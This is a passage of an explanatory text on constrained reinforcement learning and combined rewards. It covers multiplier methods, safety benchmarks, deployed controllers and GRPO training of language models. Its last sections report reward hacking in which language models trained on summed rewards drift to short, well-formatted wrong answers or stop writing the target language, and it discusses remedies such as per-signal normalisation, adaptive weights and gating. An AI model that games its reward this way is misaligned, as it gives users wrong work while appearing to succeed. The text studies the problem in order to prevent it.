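This delay can cause oscillation even when a single policy would meet the limit. A neural network changes gradually, so when recovery returns to 4, the multiplier is still high from the earlier shortfalls. Recovery then rises well above the limit, the multiplier falls too far, and the agent breaks the limit again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers know this problem as integral control, where a controller reacts only to accumulated error. They borrow the standard solution, a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its latest change:

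multiplier = max(0, K_P × current shortfall + K_I × accumulated shortfall + K_D × latest worsening)

The designer chooses the three K values. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method. The proportional term lowers the multiplier as soon as the cost falls below the limit, and the derivative term raises it while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

In simulations of a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, the proportional term removed most of the swings in cost while the robot kept earning high rewards. Making the ordinary multiplier react faster also removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term kept the cost from overshooting the limit early in training.

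Stooke and colleagues also dealt with the units problem by rescaling each policy update so that, at a multiplier of 1, the reward and the cost influenced it equally. Learning then went almost the same way whether they multiplied the rewards by 10 or by 0.1. A designer who measures activity on a new scale would probably not have to retune the multiplier.

The benefits of damping may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between damped and ordinary multipliers on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. Damping also can't help when the solution is a mixture. With K_P and K_I both set to 0.1, the fitness agent first reaches Rest in round 4, one round earlier, but then goes through the same cycle as before.

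### Constrained policy optimization

The Lagrangian method promises at most that the agent will meet its limits eventually. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), the aim is to stay close to the limits at every update. Each update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect the reward and the cost.
2. Among policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit.
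3. If there is no such policy, take a step that only reduces the cost.
4. Check the new policy against the data, and shorten the step if the estimates break the limit.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the new policy has to be close to the old one because the old policy's data can't give the exact return or cost of a different policy. The algorithm also computes the penalty weight from scratch at each update, so earlier shortfalls don't accumulate in it.

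Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can break a limit d:

cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest average change in the policy that the algorithm allows per update, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any one state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400ε. The true excess may be much smaller, but the guarantee alone is too loose to reassure someone responsible for a real robot. The practical algorithm also uses approximations that the proof doesn't cover. To leave a margin, the paper adds to the cost a prediction of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon.

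They tested the method on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. It kept the robots' unsafe behavior close to the allowed limit, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. In one task, the Lagrangian agent roughly kept to its limit until around the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its multiplier was too low to restrain it. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented breaches but could greatly reduce the reward. The fitness agent would have the same problem, choosing Rest for about 1,665 rounds before it tried anything else.

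Fixed penalties did worse. On the running task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5, agents never learned to earn any reward.

A later variant first updates the policy to increase reward, then moves it to the nearest policy that meets the limit. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, report that the variant's violations were less than a third as large as those of the best methods of the time, and that it earned around 15 per cent more reward.

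### Safety Gym

Such comparisons are hard to interpret when every research group uses its own tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to provide a common set. Its three simulated robots are a simple point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each can be assigned to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. Each pairing of robot and task comes in two versions, one with a moderate density of hazards and one with a high density, which makes 18 environments with limits. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins, and their layout changes at the start of every episode.

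In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained five algorithms on all 18 environments. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, are standard methods that ignore the hazards. The limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode. The table gives the results as a share of PPO's. "Excess cost" counts only the unsafe steps above the limit at the end of training, while "cost during training" counts all unsafe steps from the start.

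| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents nearly met the limit but lost at least two-thirds of the reward. Constrained policy optimization kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit on almost every task. This contradicts the 2017 results, although Joshua Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder. They also left out the prediction of unsafe states, which had given the 2017 agents a margin, and this may account for part of the difference. They warn that the figures may not show the best each method can do, because they ran each method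 only three times per environment and tuned the settings by hand.

The benchmark's experiments also count all hazards towards a single limit, a weakness that applies to grounded rewards generally. In the button tasks, an agent can therefore hit more gremlins and stay within the limit if it presses fewer wrong buttons. A robot that works among people would need a separate limit for each type of hazard.

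### Successors and recent results

Later benchmarks broadened the tests. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers compare reinforcement learning with traditional control engineering and add disturbances to a robot's sensors and movements. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym and adds a library of algorithms. Many newer experiments use Safety Gym's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

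Recent papers claim further progress, but they don't establish which method is best. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) report that a small change to PPO gave both better performance and tighter enforcement of limits than existing methods that learn only from their current policy's experience. They dispute the common view that enforcing limits during training lowers the final reward.

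Oscillation was still a research problem in 2026. *CSPO* (2026) presents an algorithm meant to bring an agent back within its limits faster and make it oscillate less, and compares it with ordinary and damped multipliers on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *CORMA* (2026) addresses the weakness of using a single limit by imposing two or three at once. It trains on recorded data, so the agent doesn't have to try dangerous actions while it learns.

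None of this overturns Tetteh and Fleming's finding that agents trained under average limits can still have very costly worst episodes.

### Breaches during training

An agent can meet its limits after training and still do a lot of harm while it learns. This hardly matters in a simulator, but the fitness agent learns from a real person. If each round lasts a week, she does four weeks of Push before the multiplier is large enough for the agent to choose Rest, or 34 weeks with a step of 0.01.

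These early breaches are part of how the method works. A multiplier that starts at zero equals the step size times the accumulated shortfall until it next reaches zero, so the agent can learn how much recovery matters only by falling short of it. The problem is worse when the multiplier changes slowly, and Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy.

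According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cost per step over all of training. In Safety Gym, a figure of 0.025 means the average training episode was exactly at the limit. They acknowledge that a steady agent and a wildly oscillating one can get the same figure.

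They also point out that algorithms with no stored experience or model of their environment have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A fitness agent of this kind would have to keep exhausting its user to remember that exhaustion is bad.

An action filter protects the user more directly. It checks each action the policy proposes and, if it predicts a breach, substitutes the closest action it predicts will be safe. For example, if the user slept only four hours, it could replace a hard training session with a walk. Because it acts before the harm occurs, it can protect the user from the first day, provided its predictions are good enough by then.

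A filter has to check more than the next step. A cart speeding towards the end of its track hasn't broken a limit yet, but it may already be unable to stop in time. The agent in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns which actions still leave it a way to stay safe, without direct access to the rules of its environment. In tests on a simulated two-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established methods, with comparable or better performance. It still fails sometimes because it has to learn what is safe.

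Ray and colleagues warn that filters can be sensitive to how the software represents actions. A filter also can't stop a harm that its model doesn't predict or its sensors don't measure. And if it corrects the policy often, the policy may never learn to behave safely. The designer should therefore record how often the filter steps in and test the policy in a simulator with the filter off.

### Signs of failure

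A multiplier that keeps growing is the easiest warning sign to spot. Suppose the user sets a minimum recovery of 11, which no plan can reach. The agent soon settles on Rest, but recovery stays one point short, so the multiplier rises by 0.1 every round without end. At a multiplier of 99, activity has 1 per cent of the total weight. The designer can tell an impossible limit from slow learning by checking whether the shortfall is still shrinking.

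An agent can also meet its limits by doing almost nothing. On the Doggo tasks in Safety Gym, PPO with a multiplier had very little excess cost but earned a reward of 0.0, though the same robot learned to walk well when trained without limits. It would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the costs. A minimum requirement can prevent this, and *CORMA* includes tests that set a minimum speed as well as limits on collisions and high speed.

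Rare large breaches are harder to notice because they may barely affect the average. *Saute RL* reports the average cost per episode for a simulated car and the cost that only the worst 1 per cent of episodes exceeded. An agent trained to limit its worst cases had an average cost of 1.02, and at least 90 per cent of its episodes had no cost, but the worst 1 per cent had costs of 39 or more. An agent with a damped multiplier had an average of 13.7 and costs of at least 83 in its worst 1 per cent. The agent that ignored safety had a higher average, 19.9, but a lower figure, 68, for its worst 1 per cent.

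The method from *Saute RL* did much better. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state and, in its ideal form, imposes an infinite penalty once the agent exceeds that budget, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes. The car's average cost fell to 0.22, and at least 99 per cent of its episodes had zero cost, while its reward fell only from 2.96 to 2.81. But an average of 0.22 means that the few remaining episodes had an average cost of at least 22, so a designer would still want to examine each of them.

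## Limits and combined rewards in working systems

Most of the agents described so far learned and worked in simulators, where researchers had written the hazards themselves. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups reported on agents that ran real chillers, compressed real footage, ranked videos for real viewers or controlled plasma in a fusion machine. These groups wanted better controllers and weren't testing safeguards, so most compared their agent with the system already in use. Only the video-recommendation group tested a constrained agent against a fixed weighted sum under the same live conditions.

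### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that cools a building's air. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was minus the energy the plant used. The other requirements were limits, with 59 on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings, such as a maximum water temperature. The group chose limits partly because they found it very hard to get people to state penalty values.

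The agent had no Lagrange multiplier. It filtered its options at each step:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect all the limits on settings.
2. For each combination, use ten neural networks to predict energy use and each limited sensor reading over the next 15 minutes.
3. Discard any combination that the networks predict will break a limit, with a safety margin that grows as the networks disagree.
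4. Usually choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and 5 per cent of the time try another promising one.

If no combination met all the limits, the building's ordinary rule-based controller took over. This sometimes happened because limits conflicted. The engineers then worked out which limits were necessary with Trane, the company that managed the building systems. They also relaxed limits that ruled out actions the ordinary controller took.

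The ordinary controller was also the baseline, and engineers had tuned it before the trial. For three months at each site, the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and met most sensor limits about as often as the ordinary controller. The trial didn't include a weighted-sum agent, so the savings don't show that limits work better than penalties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

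Either company could switch the agent off at any time, but only a Trane operator could switch it back on. The networks predicted sensor readings, which the software then compared with the limits, so an engineer could in principle tighten a limit without retraining the networks. The weak point was that the forecast covered only 15 minutes. That was too short for deciding how many chillers to run, because chillers shouldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so hand-written rules made that decision.

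### Compressing video to a target size

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to choose how heavily a video encoder compresses each frame. The goal was to maximize picture quality while keeping the bitrate, the amount of data per second, under a target set by the user. They measured quality by PSNR, which depends on the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels.

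No single Lagrange multiplier suits every video and target, since a static interview is much easier to compress than a sports clip. The group therefore had the agent compete with its own past. For each training video and target, the software kept running averages of the quality and the overshoot in earlier attempts. It scored a new attempt as follows:

- If the new attempt or the past average was over the target, the agent earned +1 for an overshoot no larger than the average and −1 for a larger one.
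- If both were within the target, it earned +1 for quality at least as good as the average and −1 for anything worse.

Suppose the target is 500 kilobits per second and past attempts averaged 520. An attempt at 510 earns +1 even if the picture quality is worse. Once the average is within the target, the agent can earn +1 only by staying within the target and matching or improving the quality. This reward works like a thresholded priority, and nobody has to set a weight for trading quality against bitrate.

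Mandhane and colleagues tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips, with nine targets per clip. The baseline was the standard method in libvpx, a widely used encoding library. They also trained an agent with a Lagrange multiplier, and a variant of their own agent that lost a little reward for each extra kilobit.

| Method | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
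| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| Self-competition | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| Self-competition with a small penalty | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |

At equal PSNR, the self-competing agent needed 4.7 per cent less data than libvpx, and the variant 6.3 per cent less. The agent with a multiplier was a weak baseline, since it needed over three times as much data as libvpx even after several rounds of tuning. The comparison did not include an agent with a fixed weighted sum, and the clips came from a research dataset, not live traffic.

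The bitrate target works well as a control. It is one of the policy's inputs, so a user can set a new one for every video without retraining, at least within the range used in training. But the agent exceeded the target in a fifth of cases, so a user with a strict cap would need to set the target below it. The training method also relies on encoding the same video many times, whereas a fitness agent can't repeat the same week with the same user to find out whether it has improved.

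### Recommending short videos

Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, treat watch time as the primary signal and responses such as likes, comments and shares as auxiliary signals. Most of the group worked at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They define the problem as a constrained Markov decision process with a minimum for each auxiliary signal, but their method doesn't enforce the minimums. It first trains separate policies to maximise the auxiliary signals, then trains the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to them. The number of comments can still fall, because the method limits only how much the policies' choices differ.

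For the live test, users were randomly divided into groups. The agents trained for a couple of days, and the results were measured over one day. The weighted sum added a fixed multiple of interactions to watch time. The table shows changes relative to the platform's existing ranking model.

| Agent | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
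| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage method beat the weighted sum on all four measures. Cai and colleagues count a change of 0.1 per cent in watch time or 1 per cent in interactions as significant. By that standard, watch time hardly differs between the two methods, but the gap in shares is large. The agent rewarded only for interactions did better than the two-stage method on shares, downloads and comments, so the two-stage method is best overall only if watch time should come first.

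This test comes closer than the other cases to a comparison on equal terms, but it included only one weighted sum. A larger weight on interactions might have produced more shares and only slightly less watch time. The agents also differed in more than their rewards. The weighted-sum agent used one network to predict the combined reward, even though every view produces some watch time and interactions are rare.

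In an offline test on logged data, the group kept a weighted sum but gave each signal its own value network. The estimated rate of "hate" responses fell by 29 per cent, while watch time fell by only 0.5 per cent. Likes and comments also fell. Some of the benefit of a reward vector therefore seems to come from learning each signal separately, even if the agent adds the estimates together afterwards.

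Engineers could adjust how strongly the method pulled the main policy towards the auxiliary ones, but this was a poor control. Cai and colleagues tested five strengths offline. Watch time fell as the pull grew stronger, while interactions peaked at the second-weakest setting. Strengthening the pull beyond that point to protect interactions would therefore reduce both interactions and watch time. The group nevertheless reports a full launch on the platform.

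### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained agents to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, 10,000 times a second. The agents had to keep the plasma's electric current, position and shape close to targets that changed over time, rather than maximize any of them. The software turned each error into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores with a formula that gives the worst score the most weight.

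Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one such formula:

combined score = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the score for signal i, wᵢ is its weight, and α is a number the designer sets at or below zero. At zero, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. Well below zero, the result is close to the worst score. If we divide the fitness plans' scores by 10 and use equal weights, the change is dramatic:

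| α | Push | Balance | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| −5 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

At α = −5, the agent picks Balance, but it could also gain by making a good signal worse. If Push's activity score drops from 10 to 9 and recovery stays at 1, the combined score rises slightly, from 0.110 to 0.114, because the formula gives high scores so little weight. A geometric mean, which Degrave and colleagues also used, picks Balance without this fault.

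The agents also had operating limits, such as a maximum coil current. If an agent broke one during training, the episode ended with a large penalty. All training took place in a simulator, so the breaches did no damage. The software doesn't compute the reward once the controller is running, so staying within the limits then depends on what the policy has learned.

In the main test on TCV, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 centimetres for the outline. The group considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable targets. The control was accurate, but these figures don't measure how much of that accuracy came from the way the scores were combined. Engineers trained a separate policy for each experiment, generally in one to three days, so between experiments they could change the trade-offs by changing the reward and retraining. Tracey and colleagues found they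 could also adapt an existing agent by continuing its training with a new reward.

An experiment on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, used something closer to a limit. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, wanted high plasma pressure without a tearing instability, which can abruptly end a run and damage the machine. Their reward was

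r = pressure if T < k, and k − T otherwise

where T is a model's prediction of how likely an instability is and k is the threshold. Pressure earns nothing unless the predicted risk is below the threshold.

They trained controllers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and show one run of each. The two more permissive controllers kept the plasma stable to the planned end, but the strictest one failed. It had repeatedly cut the power of the heating beams, so when an instability approached, the power was already at its minimum and could not be cut further. Engineers had set that minimum separately and left it out of the training. One run per threshold is too little evidence to rank the thresholds, but the cause of the failure is clear. A designer should train with every limit that the real machine will impose, or tightening one limit may make the agent less safe. The comparison again included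 no weighted sum, only conventional controllers. One aimed for high pressure and lost the plasma, while another kept it stable at a lower pressure.

Work on fusion has continued. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the first use of deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, with controllers that reached their targets from the first run without extra tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites further work on three other machines (EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U), some of it in simulation.

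### How far the measurements could be trusted

Most of these agents controlled quantities that engineers already knew how to measure. A lower reading on a chiller plant's energy meter almost always means that the plant used less energy, and a file's size can be measured exactly. Success with such signals is weak evidence about an agent that can gain reward by exploiting gaps in its measurements.

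In one of the cooled buildings, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. This was legitimate and saved energy. But an agent that runs right up to a measured limit leaves no margin for sensor error. If the main sensor had been the one at fault, reading 2°F too low, the same strategy would have sent out water at 47°F while the records showed full compliance.

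In video compression, the training signal didn't fully match its purpose. The self-competing agent used 4.7 per cent less data at equal PSNR, but only 0.5 per cent less at equal VMAF, a measure meant to reflect how people perceive quality. The agent hadn't cheated, but most of its gain was specific to PSNR, the measure it was trained on. Checking that the agent stays within its bitrate limit can't reveal this problem.

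The recommendation results are less conclusive. In the offline test, the weighted sum raised watch time by an estimated 1.7 per cent and "hate" responses by 28 per cent, compared with a policy that imitated the existing recommender. The two-stage method reduced those responses by 19 per cent. But the live test reported only watch time, shares, downloads and comments, all of which an agent could improve while annoying more viewers.

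The TCV engineers knew where their simulator was inaccurate, and used penalties and early episode endings to keep the agents out of those regions. This works only for known inaccuracies. When they scored an agent only on the plasma's position and current, it chose a less elongated plasma, which is easier to keep stable. That was sensible, but it also shows that an agent may change anything its reward leaves out. On DIII-D, the reward limited a risk that a model predicted, so the plasma's actual stability is better evidence of success than the low predicted risk.

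These agents had little opportunity to tamper with their measurements. The cooling agent could change 12 settings, and the compression agent chose one number per frame. An agent with general access to a computer, or one that advises a person every day, has far more ways to influence what its sensors record.

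## How an easy signal takes over when rewards are combined

Language models have that kind of freedom because they can write any text or program. Developers often train them on several signals at once. The primary signal may be whether an answer matches a known solution, or whether a program passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of what it does). Auxiliary signals may include running time, length and required format. Adding all these signals together can ruin the model's performance on the primary one, even when every measurement is accurate, because the auxiliary rewards are often much easier to earn.

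### One total for different answers

A widely used training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and the software converts each one's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO measures each response against its group, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

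Suppose a maths response earns one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A group of four might score as follows:

| Response | Correct | Brief | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Bare guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Full solution with a slip | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
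| Full solution, unfinished | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Training rewards the correct solution and the wrong guess equally. But every guess earns a point, while a full solution earns one only when it is correct. The three full solutions have an average advantage of −1/3, so on balance training on this group discourages the model from working problems out.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this loss of information "profile aliasing" in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. With equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the profiles [1,0,0] and [0,1,0] both total 1, although the first is a correct answer in the wrong format and the second is a wrong answer in the right format.

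They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about four billion parameters, on maths problems using these three signals for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and wrong answers that met both the format and length requirements, the profile [0,1,1], soon dominated.

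The takeover is hard to reverse because, when nearly all responses are short and wrong, many groups contain no correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in.

### Putting the signals on one scale

Differences in scale, such as those caused by the choice of units, can produce a similar takeover. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how closely the advantage follows each signal. If the signals are uncorrelated and the group is large, a signal's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the signals' sum. For two signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the steadier signal has little effect on training.

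MO-GRPO normalises each signal within the group before adding:

advantage = Σ (signal − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

With two uncorrelated signals, each now has a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its units.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its simplified English sentences scored 0.99 for readability. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, a measure that was not part of the training reward. GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO model's translations better 35.6 per cent of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 68.8 per cent.

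The same thing happened with translation into Chinese. The Llama model failed to write in Chinese in 14.7 per cent of cases before training, 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. But adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language cut GRPO's figure to 1.2 per cent. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. Most of the difference between the two methods had come from one loophole, writing in the wrong language, which a designer could close by hand after noticing it.

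In a test on following general instructions, one signal favoured long responses and the other favoured a set length. After training with MO-GRPO, the Qwen model's scores on both signals were almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting signals, though a method that learned nothing would have produced the same result. They also acknowledge that giving signals equal influence is a poor choice when one should matter more, such as safety over style.

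*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each signal in the same way, then normalises the total across the whole batch of prompts so that updates don't grow as designers add signals. It aims to prevent a loss of detail that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls reward collapse. If one of two responses earns nothing and the other earns one point, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better response earns one point on each of two signals. GDPO's advantages are twice as large in the second case, before it normalises across the batch.

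This doesn't remove profile aliasing. Suppose that, in a group of three, two responses earn only the first signal and the third earns only the second. GDPO computes non-zero advantages for each signal, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when the signals have equal weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO gives such a group non-zero advantages, but with equal weights this is true only before the two sets are added.

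GDPO did better than GRPO in the researchers' tests on using software tools, maths and programming. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3 per cent for one small model and 2.3 per cent for another, while keeping more responses short. In one maths experiment, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO but continued to improve under GDPO.

Liu and colleagues found that a model often pursues the easiest reward, whatever its weight. They recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. For example, a model would get no reward for brevity unless its correctness reached a threshold.

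### Weights that follow the lagging signal

Another remedy is to change the weights during training. Yuan and colleagues increase a signal's weight when it lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. Each condition gives a factor, and the software multiplies the three factors and rescales the weights so that they average 1. The factor for lagging, at their default setting, is

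S = ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all signals − average of this signal)))

If accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length average 0.95, S is about 2.58 for accuracy and 0.25 for each of the others. With the remaining factors equal, the weights become roughly 2.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.5, down from 2 under equal weights, and a correct answer that is neither short nor well formatted earns 2.5, up from 1.

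The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of maths problems and scored out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at maths than it was before training. Someone choosing by the mean of the three scores would still pick this model over the one trained with adaptive weights.

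The adaptive weights recovered accuracy, but format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with equal weights. On the AIME problems, only 42.7 per cent of responses had the right format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer working, so the model more often reaches its length limit before it finishes. These lower scores may be acceptable for a maths tutor but not for a model whose output goes straight into other software.

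With a fixed weight on accuracy twice as large as each of the others, accuracy reached 45.9, still ten points below the untrained model. Changing the training algorithm made a larger difference. With equal weights, PPO reached 54.3 and GDPO reached 52.5. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved rather than collapsing. GRPO with equal weights raised its accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6.

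Adaptive weights are also harder for people to control, because the relative weight of the signals depends on how training is going. A designer can set a lasting preference for accuracy, but the software will still add weight to whichever signal lags. If a signal lags because the model was right to ignore it, the extra weight could do harm. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method doesn't check whether the rewards are good.

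### A model of the takeover

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show when the easier behaviour will take over. An agent chooses between doing nothing useful, taking a shortcut to the auxiliary signal and making a careful attempt at the primary one. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

| Behaviour | Neither signal | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Both |
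|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 − η | 0 | η |
| Careful attempt | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | η |

Here η (eta) is the chance that a response earns both signals, and ρ (rho) is the chance that a careful attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both. A shortcut always earns the auxiliary signal, while a careful attempt sometimes earns nothing.

Li and colleagues call a rule for combining signals symmetric if swapping the signals never changes the reward. Their theorem covers symmetric rules f that pay more for one success than for none, and no less for two than for one. The plain sum is such a rule. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the shortcut to 1, even if the agent starts out strongly favouring careful attempts. The shortcut's lead in expected reward is

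(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

When η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, a careful attempt earns the primary signal 91 per cent of the time and the shortcut only 10 per cent. But the shortcut has the higher average summed reward, 1.10 compared with 1.01 for the careful attempt.

The algorithm isn't at fault here, because the shortcut is the best policy for this reward. Whether the shortcut counts as hacking depends on what the designer wants. If she values the primary signal at w_P and the auxiliary one at a lower w_A, the shortcut is the wrong choice when ρw_P is greater than w_A. If she valued both equally, it would be the right choice.

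The takeover can be slow. In one calculation that began with 45 per cent careful attempts and 5 per cent shortcuts, careful attempts became more common at first, but shortcuts made up 99 per cent after 10,235 updates. With a different starting point and different chances of success, the takeover took about a million updates. A real training run may therefore end before the shortcut takes over, and good early progress doesn't rule out a later takeover.

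GRPO can erase the effect of giving correctness a larger weight than brevity. In a group of eight answers where none is correct and one is short, the short answer's advantage is about 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 1 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The weight matters only in groups where some answer is correct, and such groups are rare on hard problems.

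Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight on the auxiliary signal, relative to the primary one, for groups of eight responses when no response can earn both. At ρ = 0.9, any weight below 1 was safe. At ρ = 0.5, the largest safe weight was 0.52 or 0.29, depending on the agent's starting point. At ρ = 0.3, it was 0.21 from one starting point, but even 0.001 was too much from the other. Real training data mixes easy and hard problems, so one weight may not suit all of them.

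Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, preserves the effect of the weights. In the model, the safe limit is then ρ. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so their experiments don't show how well it would work with a small auxiliary weight.

The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, whose advantage depends on each signal separately and not just on their sum. In calculations with groups of eight and ρ at 0.9, the shortcut still took over when η was below 0.18. Above that, the result depended on the starting point, so normalising each signal protects the primary one only when a careful attempt often earns both signals.

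### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating, which makes one signal the anchor and gives no credit for the others unless the response earns it. With primary signal P and auxiliary signal A, both 0 or 1, the reward is

r = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ (lambda) sets how much the auxiliary signal adds. The table compares this with a plain sum for λ = 1, the value they used in their main experiments.

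| Response | Sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
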